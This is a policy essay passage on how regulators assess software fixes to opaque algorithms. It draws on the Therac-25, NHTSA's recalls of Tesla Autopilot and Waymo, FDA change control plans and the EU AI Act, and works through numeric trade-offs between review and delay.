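Sometimes regulators don't need to check the software fix, because separate hardware can prevent the harm. The older Therac-20 had the same typing fault as the Therac-25, but separate circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the fault only blew fuses, usually when new students were practising on the machine. In 1987, after discussions with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), AECL announced a circuit for the Therac-25 that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after one pulse.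 Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults. An engineer can test such a circuit by exposing it to too much radiation, without knowing what might cause an overdose.

The developer of an opaque algorithm often can't fully explain why it failed. A regulator could reasonably accept one of two substitutes for that explanation. The developer could reproduce the failure often enough to measure its rate before and after the fix, or add a barrier outside the model that prevents the harm whatever the model does. Measuring the failure rate would have shown that AECL's switch repair was inadequate, and an outside barrier would have made the repair unnecessary. The regulator would still need separate evidence about whether the fix has side effects elsewhere.

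### US vehicle recalls

NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, does not approve driving software before its release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, and the agency investigates possible defects afterwards, as it told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). A recall for faulty software follows the same steps as one for faulty brakes:

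1. The manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, often under pressure from NHTSA, and reports this within five working days.
2. It chooses the remedy and describes it to NHTSA.
3. It supplies the remedy and reports each quarter how many vehicles have received it.
4. If the problem seems to continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, as it did for Waymo's school-bus fix. It can eventually order the manufacturer to do more.

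Because companies can install software remotely, they may finish a repair before the regulatory process begins. A week after Waymo finished its school-bus update, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed the company to ask whether it had made a suitable fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

The Tesla Autopilot recall went through all four steps. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse, recalled about two million cars, and supplied a software update.

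NHTSA opened a query into Tesla's Autopilot update on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the remedy. Tesla said that owners had to switch on one part of the remedy themselves and could easily switch it off. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall did not include other Tesla updates that seemed to address the same concerns. In its own tests with the camera obscured, the agency found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

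The test is stronger evidence than the crashes because it compares the two versions under the same conditions, though it covers only one way of defeating the system. About 1.8 million cars had received the update by the first quarterly report, and 20 crashes among so many could be consistent with a large improvement or none. To tell which, regulators would need to know how far those cars drove on Autopilot and how often similar cars had crashed before the update.

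By the end of 2025 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This completion rate is excellent, but it only counts cars that got the update and doesn't measure the update's effect on drivers. NHTSA does not seem to have published a conclusion more than two and a half years after opening the query.

The agency can also accept software fixes without a recall. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that lets people move a parked car by phone. Some cars had hit gates, garage doors and other parked cars, but nobody had reported an injury. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that NHTSA closed the case because the incidents were rare and minor and Tesla had updated the software, and that it did not conclude that the feature was free of defects. Accepting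 a fix this way seems a sensible use of a regulator's time when the damage is minor and happens at low speed.

A manufacturer doesn't have to prove to NHTSA in advance that its remedy won't cause other harm. If an update creates a new danger, that is a new defect that somebody has to discover. The recall process also doesn't require anyone to measure overall safety before and after an update. NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving automated driving, but to compare two versions of the software it would also need to know how many miles were driven on each.

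### Restricting where the system runs

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads had an elevated risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes these limits as an interim remedy while Waymo develops a final one.

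NHTSA replied in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo would have to amend its report because it had not described the final remedy. Waymo had also left the box for the cause of the defect blank, but the letter contains no request to fill it in.

Waymo had more trouble with closed freeway lanes. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes, including some meant to help the cars detect closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until it could find and address the root causes.

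Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, still described the remedy as under development. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's amended report of 2 July, describes the finished remedy. All the affected cars had received it by 29 June. The box for the cause is blank in this report too, but the description of the defect partly explains what went wrong. The cars had failed to recognise construction zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

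The new software recognises construction zones better, slows the car when it may be in one, and gives these zones more priority relative to other hazards. Changing that priority could cause a displaced failure. Suppose a truck swerves into the only open lane. The old software might have moved between the cones to avoid it, while the new software might brake hard in front of traffic. Braking may well be the better choice, since there could be workers behind the cones. But a regulator can't tell from a report without test results how often either would happen.

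The freeway ban is much easier to assess. A car that never enters a freeway can't enter a freeway construction zone, whatever its software would have done there. On other roads it runs the same software as before, so the evidence from earlier driving still applies. NHTSA could check compliance from location records, without access to the model.

The ban does have one obvious side effect, which is that cars take city streets instead. In an invented example, a 10-mile freeway trip becomes a 12-mile trip through the city. If cars have 0.2 injury crashes per million miles on freeways and 0.8 on city streets, the expected number per million trips rises from

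$$10 \times 0.2 = 2 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 12 \times 0.8 = 9.6.$$

The ban then improves safety only if the construction-zone fault would have caused more than 7.6 injury crashes per million such trips, which it might well not have. But a company that has driven on both kinds of road can estimate the added risk from its existing records, while no such records exist for new software.

Other restrictions are less certain to work. The flood restriction depends on knowing where and when a road is likely to flood, and a sudden storm could still flood a road while a car is on it. Restrictions also reduce a company's business, so it will want to lift them. The Phoenix restriction ended after operational changes, and the later events in the Bay Area suggest that those changes were not enough. A restriction therefore allows time to assess the software change, but somebody still has to assess it before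 the restriction ends.

### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The FDA asks for more evidence beforehand. A manufacturer must supply evidence to get the agency's clearance or approval before selling many kinds of medical device, and it generally needs a new clearance or approval for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a developer retrains its software every few months, making a new submission each time would be slow.

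In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission, provided it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), recommends three parts:

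- a description of each planned change;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, including the data, the retraining method and the results a new version must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another and what they do in combination.

The plan for a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner. The protocol might require each new version to find at least 90% of collapsed lungs and raise false alarms on at most 10% of healthy patients, on test images that the developers have kept out of training. A version that passes can go to hospitals. If a version fails, the manufacturer keeps the old one and investigates.

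How much this protects patients depends on the details of the test. If the test contains 200 collapsed lungs and the program finds 92% of them, the 95% confidence interval extends almost 4 percentage points either way, so the new version could be noticeably worse than the required 90% and still pass. If a plan let each version be 1 point worse than the last, the program could be 5 points worse after five updates. Comparing every version with the original prevents this gradual loss, which is one reason to consider the changes in combination.

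The manufacturer writes the plan before it knows which unexpected failures the device will have. Suppose hospitals discover that the program misses collapsed lungs in patients with pacemakers. The plan may allow the manufacturer to retrain the program on images of such patients, but the planned test might include too few images with pacemakers to show whether the retraining worked. A simple rule that sends every image with a pacemaker to a radiologist might be easier to check, but if the plan covers only retraining, the rule may need a new submission. The plan could therefore lead the manufacturer to choose retraining, the less predictable fix, because it already has permission to retrain.

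The FDA comes closer than NHTSA to assessing overall safety, because it weighs the whole device's benefits against its risks for the intended patients. For later changes, it relies on the tests in the plan. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but doctors often won't notice that a program has missed something. The reports also don't show how many patients the program helped. Nobody necessarily compares patients' outcomes under the old and new versions unless the plan provides for it.

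### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts its main requirements on high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. A provider, usually the developer, must assess whether its system meets the requirements before selling it, and again after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

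This definition is hard to apply to opaque algorithms. For example, a provider might fine-tune a hiring tool to stop it from giving low scores to applicants with gaps in their employment. The fine-tuning might also make the tool less accurate for older applicants. If the loss of accuracy is large enough to affect compliance, the provider needs a new assessment. But the provider will find out only if it tests for that effect, so a provider that tests less may sincerely conclude that it doesn't need one.

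For systems that keep learning after release, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, assessed at the start and described in the technical documentation. This resembles an FDA plan. However, for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the planned changes.

A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The Act does not require the provider to find the cause before acting. But after a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That would protect evidence that a quick patch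 might destroy.

The provider must show that the system still complies and judge whether its overall remaining risk is acceptable. This comes close to requiring providers to consider overall safety, and the Act also requires them to consider how their safety measures interact. Authorities can demand documents and order corrections, but they don't routinely measure the overall risk themselves.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems put on the market before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A company with an old, badly designed system therefore has a reason to keep adding small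 patches instead of rebuilding it.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. Their providers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning very large-scale dangers such as help with building biological weapons. The Commission can evaluate a model itself. If it finds serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk, and it can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

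The Commission could therefore examine a patch that made a model better at designing weapons, but it would have less reason under these rules to examine one that made a chatbot refuse harmless medical questions. Its 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. This threshold is a poor guide to side effects, because far less training had broad effects in Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment.

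### What a delay costs

Checking every fix before release would prevent some harmful updates and delay many good ones. Suppose a fix prevents 2 serious injuries a week. There is a 10% chance that it has a side effect that causes 5 injuries a week, and the company would need 8 weeks to notice and reverse it. Without a review, the expected harm from side effects is

$$0.1 \times 5 \times 8 = 4 \text{ injuries}.$$

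A review that catches half of the bad side effects prevents 2 injuries on average. Each week of waiting results in 2 injuries, so the review is worthwhile only if it takes less than a week. This calculation leaves out the time needed to write a new fix after a rejection, which makes the review look slightly better than it is.

The answer depends heavily on how long it takes to notice the side effect. If a staged release and a quick rollback limit it to 1 week, the review prevents only 0.25 injuries and has to finish within a day to be worth the delay. If the side effect is subtle and lasts a year, the review prevents 13 injuries and could take more than six weeks and still be worthwhile. Advance review is most useful for side effects that nobody would notice quickly, such as a program missing more disease in one group of patients. But reviewers catch those only if they test for them, and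 an agency that checks just the original failure would impose the delay without much of the benefit.

A temporary restriction also makes waiting less dangerous. If the original failure causes 2 injuries a week and the restriction cuts that to 0.1 without causing other harm, the review in the first example can take up to 20 weeks before the delay causes more injuries than it prevents. Waymo could impose its flood restriction within a day because it did not need NHTSA's approval first. A regulator could continue to let companies impose restrictions without approval but ask for evidence before they lift them.

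Switching the system off works less well where people depend on it. If a hospital has no radiologist at night, switching off the program that looks for collapsed lungs may leave patients' X-rays unread. The regulator then has to compare an imperfect program, a hurried fix and no program. It might reasonably let a few hospitals with a radiologist on duty try the fix first, while the others keep the old version and have a doctor check the X-rays of patients with pacemakers.
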